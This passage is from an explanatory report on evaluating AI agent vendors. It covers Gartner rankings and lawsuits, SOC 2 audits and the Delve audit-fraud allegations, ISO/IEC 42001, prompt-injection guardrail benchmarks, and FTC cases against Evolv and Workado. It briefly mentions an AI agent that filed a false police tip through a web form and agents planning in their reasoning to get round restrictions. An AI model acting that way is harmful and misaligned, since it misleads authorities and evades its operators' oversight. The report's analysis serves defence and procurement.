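A vendor could still gain from paying even if every analyst obeyed these rules. "Market understanding" is one of Gartner's 15 criteria, and Gartner describes Visionaries as vendors that "align with the Gartner view of how a market will evolve". A vendor that pays for regular conversations about market trends will learn that view in detail. It can then build its strategy around that view, or at least describe its strategy in Gartner's terms, and an honest analyst will score it higher, though the benefit may be quite small.

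### Whether payment buys a better rank

There is little causal evidence that vendors can improve their positions in analyst rankings by paying. The sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams have done some of the most detailed research on analyst firms, including their book *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016). They argue that Magic Quadrants reshape markets as well as describe them, since buyers use the charts to compare vendors and vendors respond to how analysts have classified them. This helps explain why vendors care so much about their positions, but it doesn't establish that paying improves them.

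Comparing the rankings of clients and non-clients wouldn't be enough to show whether payment improves a vendor's ranking, because large vendors tend to buy more research and also have the customers and finances that analysts reward. Imagine 40 large vendors, of which 80% are clients and 50% are Leaders, and 60 small vendors, of which 30% are clients and 10% are Leaders. Suppose payment has no effect, so that within each group clients and non-clients are equally likely to be Leaders. About 36% of all clients would still be Leaders, compared with 16% of non-clients, because more of the clients are large.

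A better study would copy Jiang and colleagues' study of Moody's and S&P. Some vendors presumably subscribe to only one of Gartner and Forrester, and some switch. If a vendor's position improved at one firm after it became a client there, but not at the other, payment would be a plausible explanation. Outsiders would need to know who pays each firm and when. The firms could disclose this without revealing what clients discussed with analysts.

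### Two vendors that sued

Vendors have tried to prove in court that Gartner's rankings were unfair. ZL Technologies, which sells email archiving software, sued for $132 million in damages in May 2009 after Gartner had repeatedly placed it among the Niche Players. ZL made seven claims, including defamation and false statements about Gartner's own services and Symantec's products, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2010).

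Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed the case that autumn. He reasoned that the "general tenor" of the report "negates the impression that Gartner is asserting an objective fact" (Daily Research News Online, 2009, *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case*). ZL had pointed out that Gartner advertised its research as independent and objective. The court treated that claim as puffery, the legal term for sales talk too vague to be true or false (Tushnet, 2009, *software ranking mere opinion not fact*). Fogel let ZL amend part of its complaint but dismissed the new version in 2010. ZL appealed, and the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011).

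Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit ‘misleading’* reports ZL's argument that companies "expect better from Gartner than mere opinions-not-based-on-fact" when they have serious problems to solve. Buyers might find this persuasive, and companies probably do expect better, since Gartner charges for expertise. But an opinion based on a lot of research is still an opinion, and the courts had to decide only whether "Niche" was a statement that somebody could prove false.

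NetScout, which sells network-monitoring software, went further and attacked Gartner's business model. In a 2014 lawsuit quoted in Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model*, NetScout called the model "extortionate by its very nature" and alleged that Gartner rewarded clients who spent heavily. A Connecticut court refused to throw the case out in December 2015, according to APMdigest's *Connecticut Court Issues Decision in Favor of NetScout*. But in September 2017, the court ruled for Gartner without a trial. Gartner (2017) welcomed the decision and described itself as "not 'pay for play'".

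The Connecticut Supreme Court agreed with the lower court in 2020, holding that all the statements NetScout had challenged were opinions, according to Justia's *Netscout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc*. Midpage's *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner* adds that NetScout had produced no credible evidence that payment correlated with rank.

That failure counts in Gartner's favour, because NetScout had a strong motive to find such evidence and several years of litigation in which to look for it. But Gartner (2020) overstated the result when it announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". The court found only that one vendor hadn't proved its accusation. It didn't examine how Gartner ranks vendors and find no bias.

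Vendors brought both cases, so the courts didn't decide what Gartner owes a buyer. But a buyer that chose a Leader's agent and lost money would probably face the same argument, along with the reports' disclaimers. Buyers would be unwise to count on compensation from the analyst.

More specific statements can be easier to challenge in court. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived a lawsuit against Malwarebytes, a security company that had labelled a competitor's programs "malicious" and "threats". Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, reports that the judges didn't revive the claim over a vaguer label, "potentially unwanted programs". She also observes that courts seem more willing to find a factual claim when a company criticises a rival than when it praises itself, so a buyer shouldn't rely on a vendor's advertising either. Unlike a place among the Leaders, a factual promise in the contract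 would bind the vendor, so the buyer can ask for one, such as a promise that the agent will never submit a web form without a person's approval.

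## SOC 2 reports and the Delve affair

An accountant preparing a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report has to check a vendor's claims against its records, which analysts don't do for a ranking. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* dates these reports to 2011 and calls them "a badge of trust". The AICPA, the professional body for America's certified public accountants (CPAs), writes the rules for the reports, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign one.

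A SOC 2 report is worth little if nobody did the checks. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a start-up whose software prepares companies for SOC 2 audits, accused it of writing the auditors' conclusions before any audit took place. Delve denies the accusation.

### How a SOC 2 audit works

The vendor describes its system and lists its controls, which are the procedures and safeguards it says it uses. The accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. The five groups of criteria are security, which is compulsory, and availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which are optional.

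A Type I report covers a single date, and the accountant judges only whether the controls are well designed. A Type II report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and the accountant also tests whether the controls worked. Type II is much stronger evidence, because a vendor can write a good policy the day before a Type I audit and never follow it.

Suppose a vendor lists the control "an engineer approves every change to the agent's instructions" and made 120 changes during the period. The auditor might pick 25 of them and look for a record of each approval. If all 25 have one, the auditor writes "no exceptions noted". If six of the 120 changes had no approval, the sample would have a 24% chance of missing all six. This is a reasonable test of whether the vendor follows its own procedure, but it doesn't check whether the approved instructions were good.

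The vendor chooses which product the report covers, which of the optional criteria to include, which controls to list and which accountant to hire. Two vendors with clean reports may therefore have had very different things examined. The report gives an accountant's opinion, which can come with reservations and a list of failed tests, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, explains why a SOC 2 report isn't a certification.

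### What auditors don't test in an agent

SOC 2 auditors usually check who can access the vendor's systems, how the vendor approves changes, and how it responds to incidents. All three matter for agents. An intruder who could edit an agent's instructions could make it do almost anything, and Anthropic found its agent's false police tip in logs that a badly run company might not have kept.

But no SOC 2 criterion limits how often an agent may do something harmful, and the auditor doesn't have to run the agent. Before the tip to the Philadelphia police, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic gave its agent written prohibitions without checking whether they covered web forms.

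Processing integrity comes closest to agent safety, because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. An agent that submits a form nobody wanted arguably fails on authorisation. But the vendor can leave processing integrity out of the report, and even if the vendor includes it, the accountant tests only the controls that the vendor listed.

The audit may also exclude the model. Many agent vendors rent a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The rules let a vendor name such a supplier and leave out the supplier's controls, which accountants call the carve-out method. The report also lists controls that the customer has to operate. For an agent, these might include limiting which records it can reach. A buyer who never reads the list may assume the vendor handles these controls.

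A vendor could use the same rules to offer much better evidence. For example, it could list a control that requires it to run 500 sessions with planted commands before each release and hold back any version that obeys more than 1% of the commands. A Type II auditor would check that the vendor ran the tests and held back the versions that failed. The auditor wouldn't necessarily know whether the tests were any good, but the buyer would have a failure rate and could ask the vendor about the tests.

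### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which a company runs its AI work. A certifier examines that system and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

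The company must assess how its AI systems could affect people and decide how to test those systems. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for agents, and the certifier doesn't test the agent. A certificate is therefore evidence about how the vendor runs its company. In the earlier calculation, a strict certificate of this kind raised a buyer's confidence in the agent only from 74% to 79%.

| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 |
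|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A licensed accounting firm | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| What they examine | The vendor's description and the design of its controls | The same, and whether the controls worked | The vendor's system for managing AI |
| Time covered | One date | Usually 3 to 12 months | Three years, with yearly audits |
| What a buyer usually gets | A confidential report | A confidential report with each test and its result | A short certificate |
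| Must they test the agent's behaviour? | No | No | No |

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025 and sets rules for the certifiers. They must use auditors who understand AI, spend enough time on each audit, and not consult for the companies they certify. Otherwise, a certifier could end up auditing a risk assessment it had designed itself. TrustArc, which advises applicants on closing gaps before it certifies them, would probably have to stop giving that advice if it wanted to certify companies under these rules.

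But the ban on consulting leaves a large gap because it applies only to the certifier. A separate software company can still prepare the client's paperwork and recommend someone to approve it. SOC 2 similarly separates the people who set up the controls from the accountant who judges them, and Delve's accuser says the company violated that separation.

### The leaked reports

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), from MIT's student newspaper The Tech, puts the company's valuation at $300 million. Delve promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days instead of months. Outside accountants were responsible for signing the reports.

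In late December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email claiming that their confidential audit reports were fraudulent and that a Google spreadsheet linking to them had been public. An employee of one customer, using the name DeepDelver, then examined the files with people from other customers. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and that accounting firms signed them without checking.

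The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same clumsy stock sentence about security software in 493 of them. This repetition does not by itself prove that accountants failed to examine the companies properly. The sentence comes from the system description, which is the client's part of the report, and a client may use a template for it.

The accountant's part of the reports is more damaging. According to DeepDelver, all 259 of the Type II reports contained identical tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor reported being unable to test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. The auditor also reported no security incidents and no significant changes in the roles of key staff at any of the companies. The sentence about incidents was missing the same "were" in every report.

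Some of these companies were probably so new that they had few customers to lose. But even if each company independently had a 99% chance of losing no customers over three months, the chance that all 259 would lose none is about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be less than one in 500,000. Either the companies were extraordinarily lucky, or nobody checked whether each one had lost customers.

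The order of events also looks bad, because some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its company or a signature. In one row of the spreadsheet, somebody had typed "g" as the company's name, apparently to test the software, and the resulting draft included an independent auditor's report on "g".

An accountant could still have done real work later and replaced the draft conclusions. DeepDelver therefore compared drafts with final reports and says the text was the same. In its main example, the report for the payments company Ziina, the only difference was the accounting firm's digital signature. This comparison matters more than the 493 matching sentences because it addresses the most plausible innocent explanation. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, since they should record what each auditor looked at, but the leak consisted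 of reports and forms.

DeepDelver also describes using Delve as a customer. The software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, which the customer could accept with a click. Delve allegedly marked security training and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done neither. The customer's public "trust page" showed a full set of security measures before the work started, and more than half of them were still missing when it ended.

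These parts rest largely on the word of DeepDelver, an anonymous and dissatisfied customer. DeepDelver does admit to things that a person inventing a story would probably leave out. It says it knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them, and later said nothing ("kept our mouths shut") when Delve's software gave its potential buyers false answers about security. If that is true, the customer, which was selling its own software, was also partly responsible for the misleading evidence.

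### Delve's denial

Kaushik told customers that the December email's claims were "falsified" and that their audit reports remained valid. But he confirmed that a document with customer information and links to draft reports had been publicly visible, which he blamed on human error.

In a video on 3 April, after DeepDelver's article had spread, the founders called it part of a "coordinated smear campaign" and a cyberattack by someone who wasn't a whistleblower. Kaushik complained of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech. A statement the next day said Delve hadn't commented earlier because of "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations", according to Infinity Compliance, a trade publication.

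Delve's most substantial defence, reported in Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, is that the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. That is partly true. The AICPA prescribes the structure of a SOC 2 report, accountants use much the same wording in their opinions, and small software companies often have similar controls. But a template can't establish that a particular company lost no customers between July and September. To answer the accusation, Delve or the accounting firms would need to show what somebody checked at each company.

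How the files became public has little bearing on whether the reports were honest. DeepDelver could have bad motives and still be right about text that anyone with the files can search. The claims about who knew what inside Delve are much harder to check and remain allegations.

### The firms that signed

DeepDelver says that over the previous six months, more than 99% of Delve's clients used two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, a standard for information security. Delve had advertised auditors based in the United States. DeepDelver looked up the firms' American addresses, found mailboxes, virtual offices and a home, and concluded that both firms operated from India.

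If so, Delve misled its customers about whom they were hiring. But an accountant in India can test controls as well as one in the United States, so the location isn't evidence of a bad audit. The price is more worrying. DeepDelver contacted Gradient as a potential customer and says a Gradient director offered ISO 27001 and SOC 2 together for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work on two audits. The plants in Gujarat that paid a quarter of the cost of a proper audit got invented readings.

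The case against a third firm, Accorian, is weaker. One leaked draft had Accorian's cover but Accorp's licence number. This shows only that somebody put Accorian's name on the template, though DeepDelver treats it as a sign that the firms were interchangeable. A finished Accorian report that DeepDelver obtained for another company had the correct sign-off.

DeepDelver is less critical of Prescient Assurance, which audited the AI coding company Lovable. Prescient's tests and conclusions looked specific to Lovable, but the report's system description contained Delve's stock text, including its mistakes. DeepDelver thinks Delve probably misled Prescient with false evidence. If that is right, even an accountant who does the work can be fooled by documents that look genuine.

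### Customers and investors leave

Y Combinator, the start-up investor whose training programme Delve went through in 2024, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways".

Inc. reports that Lovable, the dictation company Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival software. According to Infinity Compliance, Lovable also said it wasn't a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left Delve before the story broke.

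Delve's customers had reasons to leave even if they believed the founders. Their own buyers would now ask about any report Delve had helped prepare, and getting a new audit was probably easier than defending the old report. Some customers also handle Americans' health records, and The Tech notes that violating the law that protects those records can bring up to ten years in prison, so a company that had wrongly believed it was complying would want to find out quickly.

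KPMG, a large accounting firm, draws a similar lesson in *Beyond checkbox*. KPMG argues that a company loses credibility if its auditor isn't independent, so companies should ask auditors about conflicts of interest before hiring them. KPMG sells audits and would benefit from such caution, but the advice is sound. Its weakness is that the company loses credibility only after someone discovers the problem. Until then, a vendor with a lenient auditor gets the same badge for less money.

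### Why buyers didn't notice

DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve shows how price and speed came to dominate. Delve first asked for $15,000, then $13,000, and insisted it would lose money if it went any lower. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid the hackers $30 an hour, and DeepDelver says the test never took place.

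Delve also said that customers would need only about ten hours of work and that none had ever failed an audit. The perfect record should have prompted questions, although it doesn't prove that anything was wrong, because many vendors fix their problems before an auditor arrives. But customers who wanted a SOC 2 report quickly had good reason to see that record as an advantage.

Quite a few large companies among the customer's own buyers "won't even look at your report", DeepDelver writes, and only recorded that it existed. Other buyers asked for the documents behind the report, such as the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and some caught the problem that way. The customer couldn't produce honest answers, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly.

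However, a careful buyer could easily have missed the copying, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a buyer usually reads one vendor's report at a time. The sentence "no customers left during the period" looks absurd only when it appears in 259 reports. Before the leak, only Delve, the accounting firms and perhaps a few large buyers could have compared many reports.

### Weak checks on the accountants

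State boards license accounting firms, and other accountants review their work. The AICPA says firms in its peer review programme need a review once every three years. The firm under review normally chooses and pays the reviewer, so peer review has the same conflict of interest as an audit paid for by the seller.

The reviewer reads a sample of the firm's audit files. If a firm signed 250 SOC 2 reports a year and a reviewer read one every three years, the reviewer would read one report in 750. By comparison, engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated one in five of the auditors' pollution readings.

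Peer reviewers also don't repeat the audit. They look at what the accountant put in the file, whereas the colleges went back to the chimney. If the file contains minutes of a board meeting that never happened, the reviewer can confirm that the accountant had evidence of a meeting, but normally won't learn that the evidence was false. To back-check a SOC 2 report, someone would have to go to the vendor and test some of its controls again.

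Accountants had worried about fast audits before DeepDelver published anything. The Journal of Accountancy warned in February 2026 that an auditor's independence could be in doubt if the auditor accepts an unrealistic deadline, or if the software company that referred the client promises a favourable result. The article also quotes advice to report audit firms that don't follow the standards to the state board, which can take away a licence. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a client who got an easy audit is unlikely to complain.

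### The AICPA's response

The AICPA published several warnings in the weeks after DeepDelver's article. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, from 6 April, told accountants to watch for contracts that give a software company control over an audit's scope, timing or evidence. A week later, the ethics staff published AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), a guide to business arrangements with these companies. Clearer independence rules for this kind of work took effect on 15 June, though they weren't a response to Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements* explains that accountants had been working from rules written mostly for audits of financial statements.

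The most useful change is in peer review, where the AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers should ask how a firm uses outside software, whether it finished its audits implausibly fast, and whether it adapted each audit to the client. If they see warning signs, they may compare several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests. Such identical work doesn't meet the standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its audits.

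Comparing five of a firm's reports is much more likely to reveal copying than reading one. Suppose a firm copies half of its reports from a template and a reviewer picks five at random. The chance that at least two are copies, so that the reviewer can spot the match, is about 81%. With one report the chance is zero, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the firm copies only a fifth of its reports, the chance with five falls to 26%, so the check works best against firms that copy a lot.

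Comparing the text of reports also works best against careless firms. DeepDelver could find the copying by searching for a sentence because nobody had reworded it. A language model could reword every report and invent different board minutes for each client, and a reviewer comparing them would find nothing. Checking how quickly the audits were done would still help, because an accountant can't honestly test three months of controls for dozens of companies in a few days.

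From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which audits to examine. The AICPA also has an older programme in which a specialist checks a peer reviewer's conclusions about a particular audit, and it is applying extra scrutiny to reviews of SOC 2 firms. The Journal of Accountancy says this programme is effective at improving both firms and reviewers. It is the closest thing SOC 2 has to a back-check, but the specialist still works from the accountant's file.

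The AICPA is also revising the criteria. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group has published a draft and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The stated aim is to make the reports more relevant, usable and valuable.

How useful the final criteria are to buyers of agents would depend more on what accountants must do about AI than on whether the criteria mention it. Requiring vendors to have an AI policy would add little to what ISO/IEC 42001 already covers. If vendors had to report how often each version of their agent took unauthorised actions, accountants would have a number to check. Vendors would still choose and pay the accountants, though.

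## Vendors' claims about guardrails

Vendors advertise figures for how well their guardrails work, usually the percentage of attacks or harmful content they stop. No accountant has to check these figures. Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, notes that some vendors report detection accuracy of 95–98% or higher. Such figures are more relevant to agent safety than a SOC 2 report or an analyst's ranking because they concern what the product does. But buyers can learn little from a percentage without knowing what the vendor tested.

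### Detection rates and false alarms

Suppose attackers make 20,000 attempts a month on a company's agents, and a guardrail blocks 99% of them. The other 200 get through, and although the model may refuse to act on some, that is still a lot of chances to make an agent leak a file or pay a false invoice. At that block rate, an attacker needs only about 70 independent attempts to have an even chance of getting one past the guardrail.

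A guardrail also stops some harmless actions. If the same agents take a million normal actions a month and the guardrail has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly stops 10,000. Checking those at two minutes each would take 333 hours a month, about the work of two full-time employees. With 20,000 attacks a month, about a third of all alarms would be false. With only 200 attacks, 98% would be false, and the people checking them might well start approving everything.

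A small test can also overstate how well a guardrail works. A guardrail that blocks 97% of attacks has about a one-in-five chance of blocking at least 99 in a test of 100. A vendor that ran five such tests and advertised the best result would have about a two-in-three chance of being able to claim 99%. This is a form of ratings shopping in which the vendor chooses among its own tests. A buyer facing 20,000 attacks a month would expect 200 to succeed, but about 600 would.

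Developers often train guardrails on collections of known attacks, and the same attacks can turn up in the test. Suppose a guardrail catches every attack it was trained on and 80% of new ones. If four fifths of the test attacks were also in its training data, it would score 96%. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* therefore advises buyers to ask which datasets the vendor used for training and how much they overlap with the test. Defences that almost never fail in their makers' tests also often fail when testers adapt their attacks to them.

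### Amazon's 88%

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says its Bedrock Guardrails product helps customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", meaning text and images, which sounds like a detection rate. When AWS announced the general release of its image filter on its news blog, it wrote instead that the filter worked "with up to 88% accuracy". HKU SPACE's *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a republished AWS post, has a third version, "blocking up to 88% more undesirable and harmful multimodal content".

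These are three different claims.

| Wording | What it would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 88% of harmful content | The filter stops 88 of every 100 harmful items | 12 get through, and the number of false alarms is unknown |
| 88% accuracy | The filter is right about 88 of every 100 items, harmful or not | If 5% of items are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 95% accurate |
| Blocks 88% more | The filter stops 1.88 times as many harmful items as something else does | If the model alone stops 20 of 100, the total is about 38 |

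AWS probably ran one test that several people then described differently. A buyer can't tell which description is right, because none of the three sentences gives the test set, the false-alarm rate or what the filter was compared with. "Up to" weakens the claim further, since a filter that stopped 88% of violent images and 40% of other harmful images would arguably satisfy it.

The number also doesn't measure whether an agent behaves safely. AWS introduced the image filter to detect toxic content, and a toxicity filter would probably have let through the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which was a politely worded entry in a web form.

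AWS makes a bolder claim for another part of the product, Automated Reasoning, which it says identifies correct model responses with "up to 99% accuracy". This feature is meant to catch factual errors, so it could be very useful to a company whose agent answers questions about refunds. But an agent can describe the refund policy correctly and then refund the wrong customer.

AWS's documentation is clearer about scope. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the filters cover user inputs and model responses, but not "reasoning content blocks", the working notes that some models write before they answer. A buyer who wants to catch an agent planning in those notes to get round a restriction would need something else.

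### Two comparisons of guardrails

Comparisons of several products on one test should be more useful than each vendor's own number. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* gives results for four guardrails meant to catch commands planted in an agent's input. But GuardionAI appears to have produced the benchmark, and the company's own product ranks first.

| Guardrail | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs stopped | Factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack |
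|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 5.2 |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 11.6 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 19 |

GuardionAI's product caught three times as many attacks as Microsoft's, but it also stopped about one harmless input in six. Developers can make any guardrail catch more attacks by setting it to raise the alarm more readily, so the table doesn't show which product is better at telling attacks from normal work. To find out, a tester would have to set all four to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many attacks they caught. NeuralTrust reports that its guardrails beat two rivals "at matched operating points", which is the right way to compare them, but NeuralTrust ran the test itself.

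The ranking uses the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The published rates imply that a little under 60% of the test inputs were attacks. A useless guardrail that blocked every input would therefore score about 73% and rank second, ahead of Microsoft at 43%.

Real traffic contains far fewer attacks. If a million inputs included 1,000 attacks, GuardionAI's product would catch 846 of them and block about 163,000 harmless inputs. Amazon's would catch 57 and block about 3,000 harmless ones. Few companies would want either result, although both products might do better with other settings.

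*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026) reports a much higher false-alarm rate for Amazon's product. It wrongly stopped 10.2% of the harmless samples, compared with 0.3% in the other benchmark, though this was still the second-lowest rate among the products compared in the paper.

Both figures could be correct. In the second test, reviewers chose the harmless samples from mostly harmful datasets, picking borderline cases that shared some features with attacks. According to the evaluation, false alarms are much more common on such samples than on ordinary ones. A hard test like this helps find a guardrail's weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often customers would be interrupted. An easy test may understate the interruptions for companies whose normal work resembles an attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails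 of several AI platforms and found that they commonly mistook harmless code-review requests for attacks. A software company could therefore get many more false alarms from the same product than a travel agency would.

Most of the firms publishing these comparisons also sell guardrails or security tests, so they have a reason to make rival products, or guardrails in general, look weak. Their numbers may still be right, but a buyer should treat a vendor's measurements of a competitor's product about as cautiously as its measurements of its own product.

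### The vendors' side

Vendors can fairly reply that nobody should rely on a guardrail alone. Palo Alto Networks warns that doing so "creates a false sense of security", since attackers adapt to fixed defences. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) adds that, more fundamentally, language models have no built-in way to tell commands from material they are only supposed to read. On this view, a guardrail that misses some attacks is still worth having as one layer among several.

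The arithmetic supports this if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, or 200 of the 20,000 monthly attempts. But an attack that gets past one filter may be unusually likely to get past the next. If the second layer misses half of what gets past the first, 1,000 attempts succeed. Unit 42 found that when malicious requests got past the input filter and the model produced harmful content, the output filter sometimes missed it too. False alarms also add up. Two layers that each wrongly block 1% of normal actions would together block nearly 20,000 in a million.

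Layers of defense that work differently are less likely to fail together. An agent without permission to make payments can't make one, however someone words the request. A vendor that defends a mediocre detection rate by pointing to other layers should be able to name them. A buyer can then check whether they are more filters of the same type.

Vendors also update their guardrails quickly, sometimes within days of learning about a new attack, so an outside test can be out of date when it appears. Vendors' own figures can go out of date in the same way. AWS announced a preview of its image filter in 2024, quoted a figure of 88% when the filter came out of preview, and gives the same figure on its product page. If updates have since made the filter better or worse, that figure is now too low or too high.

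Finally, vendors complain that tests don't match real deployments. AWS sells "configurable safeguards" that each customer adapts to its own application, and a tester who uses the default settings may underrate them. The complaint is reasonable, and the gap between 0.3% and 10.2% shows how much the choice of test can matter. But it's also a reason to doubt a percentage on a product page, which wasn't measured in the buyer's own deployment.

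### Evolv's weapons scanners

American law requires companies to have evidence for factual claims in their advertising. The FTC, which also took action against TRUSTe, has enforced this requirement against sellers of AI products. One was Evolv, whose scanners check people for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. As with an AI guardrail, setting a weapons scanner to miss fewer threats means it raises more false alarms.

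Evolv claimed that its AI scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. By the time the FTC acted in November 2024, the scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. According to the FTC's complaint, they missed a seven-inch knife used to stab a student at a school in October 2022. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%, so catching more weapons also meant stopping more people who carried only harmless items.

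Evolv also had an outside test report to show customers. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, organised a trial of the scanner at a stadium in Ohio. NCS4 gave Evolv 2.84 out of 3 in its public report, released in March 2022. Evolv called this "third party validation" from a "trusted, fully independent third party".

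A longer, private report gave customers much more information. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that the scanner scored only 1.3 out of 3 for large knives and missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. NBC Chicago likewise gives a detection rate of 58%, while IPVM, the research firm that obtained the report through a public records request, puts it at 53%. The difference matters little because 24 walkthroughs are too few to measure the rate well. A result of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 78%, but not with detecting all weapons.

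IPVM found that the public report combined eight separate assessments of metal detection into one average of 2.7, which hid the low score. If knives scored 1.3, the other seven must have averaged 2.9. The overall score also included near-certain passes, such as whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection. A guardrail vendor could similarly hide poor results on planted commands by averaging them with its results on rude language.

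IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv paid for the trial behind the report, at a price two sources estimated at about $20,000, and sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons listed at $10,000 each. Evolv also drafted the criteria for scoring its own product. Its staff then went through at least 14 drafts of the report, deleting the knife score and the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency" to potential customers. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete another low score, but NCS4 refused.

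NCS4 disputes part of this account. It says it used tracked changes only to collect Evolv's feedback, kept control of the report, and had evaluators approve any changes to their comments. Evolv offered the full report to security professionals who signed a non-disclosure agreement, and says that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint. That argument has some merit, and guardrail vendors can make it too. But the BBC published the overall miss rate without revealing which knives got through, and Evolv could have done the same.

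In defending itself, NCS4 also rejected the description of its work that Evolv had used to sell the product. It told IPVM that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities" and that the vendor approves the criteria.

The FTC brought a separate charge over the report. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) says Evolv allegedly hid that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative results and sponsored the luncheons. In the settlement, Evolv agreed not to misrepresent its scanners' performance or "the results of any testing", and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It paid nothing, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't use this kind of lawsuit to recover money for past deception. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company disagrees with the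 allegations, admits no wrongdoing and says it is pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology".

The settlement came more than two and a half years after the public report. A school that had asked for the full report in 2022 would have learned about the knives much sooner.

### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy, mostly to marketers, students and other writers. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces that figure to test results from students in Norway, who had built the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis and published it with those results. Workado hadn't built or tested the model itself.

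The 98.3% figure was real, but it applied to academic text. The students had trained their model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On other kinds of text, its best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of AI-written texts. Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy, so the lower figures, which were publicly available, were the relevant ones.

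The FTC's own summary was slightly wrong. Its press release said that the tool was 53% accurate on general text and "did no better than a coin toss", but 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the tool caught. If half the test texts were by people and both figures came from the same test, the tool must have been right about roughly 96% of the human texts. It would have wrongly flagged about 4% of them, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The FTC was still right that the advertisement was misleading, but even a regulator can confuse two percentages when a seller doesn't publish detection and false-alarm rates separately.

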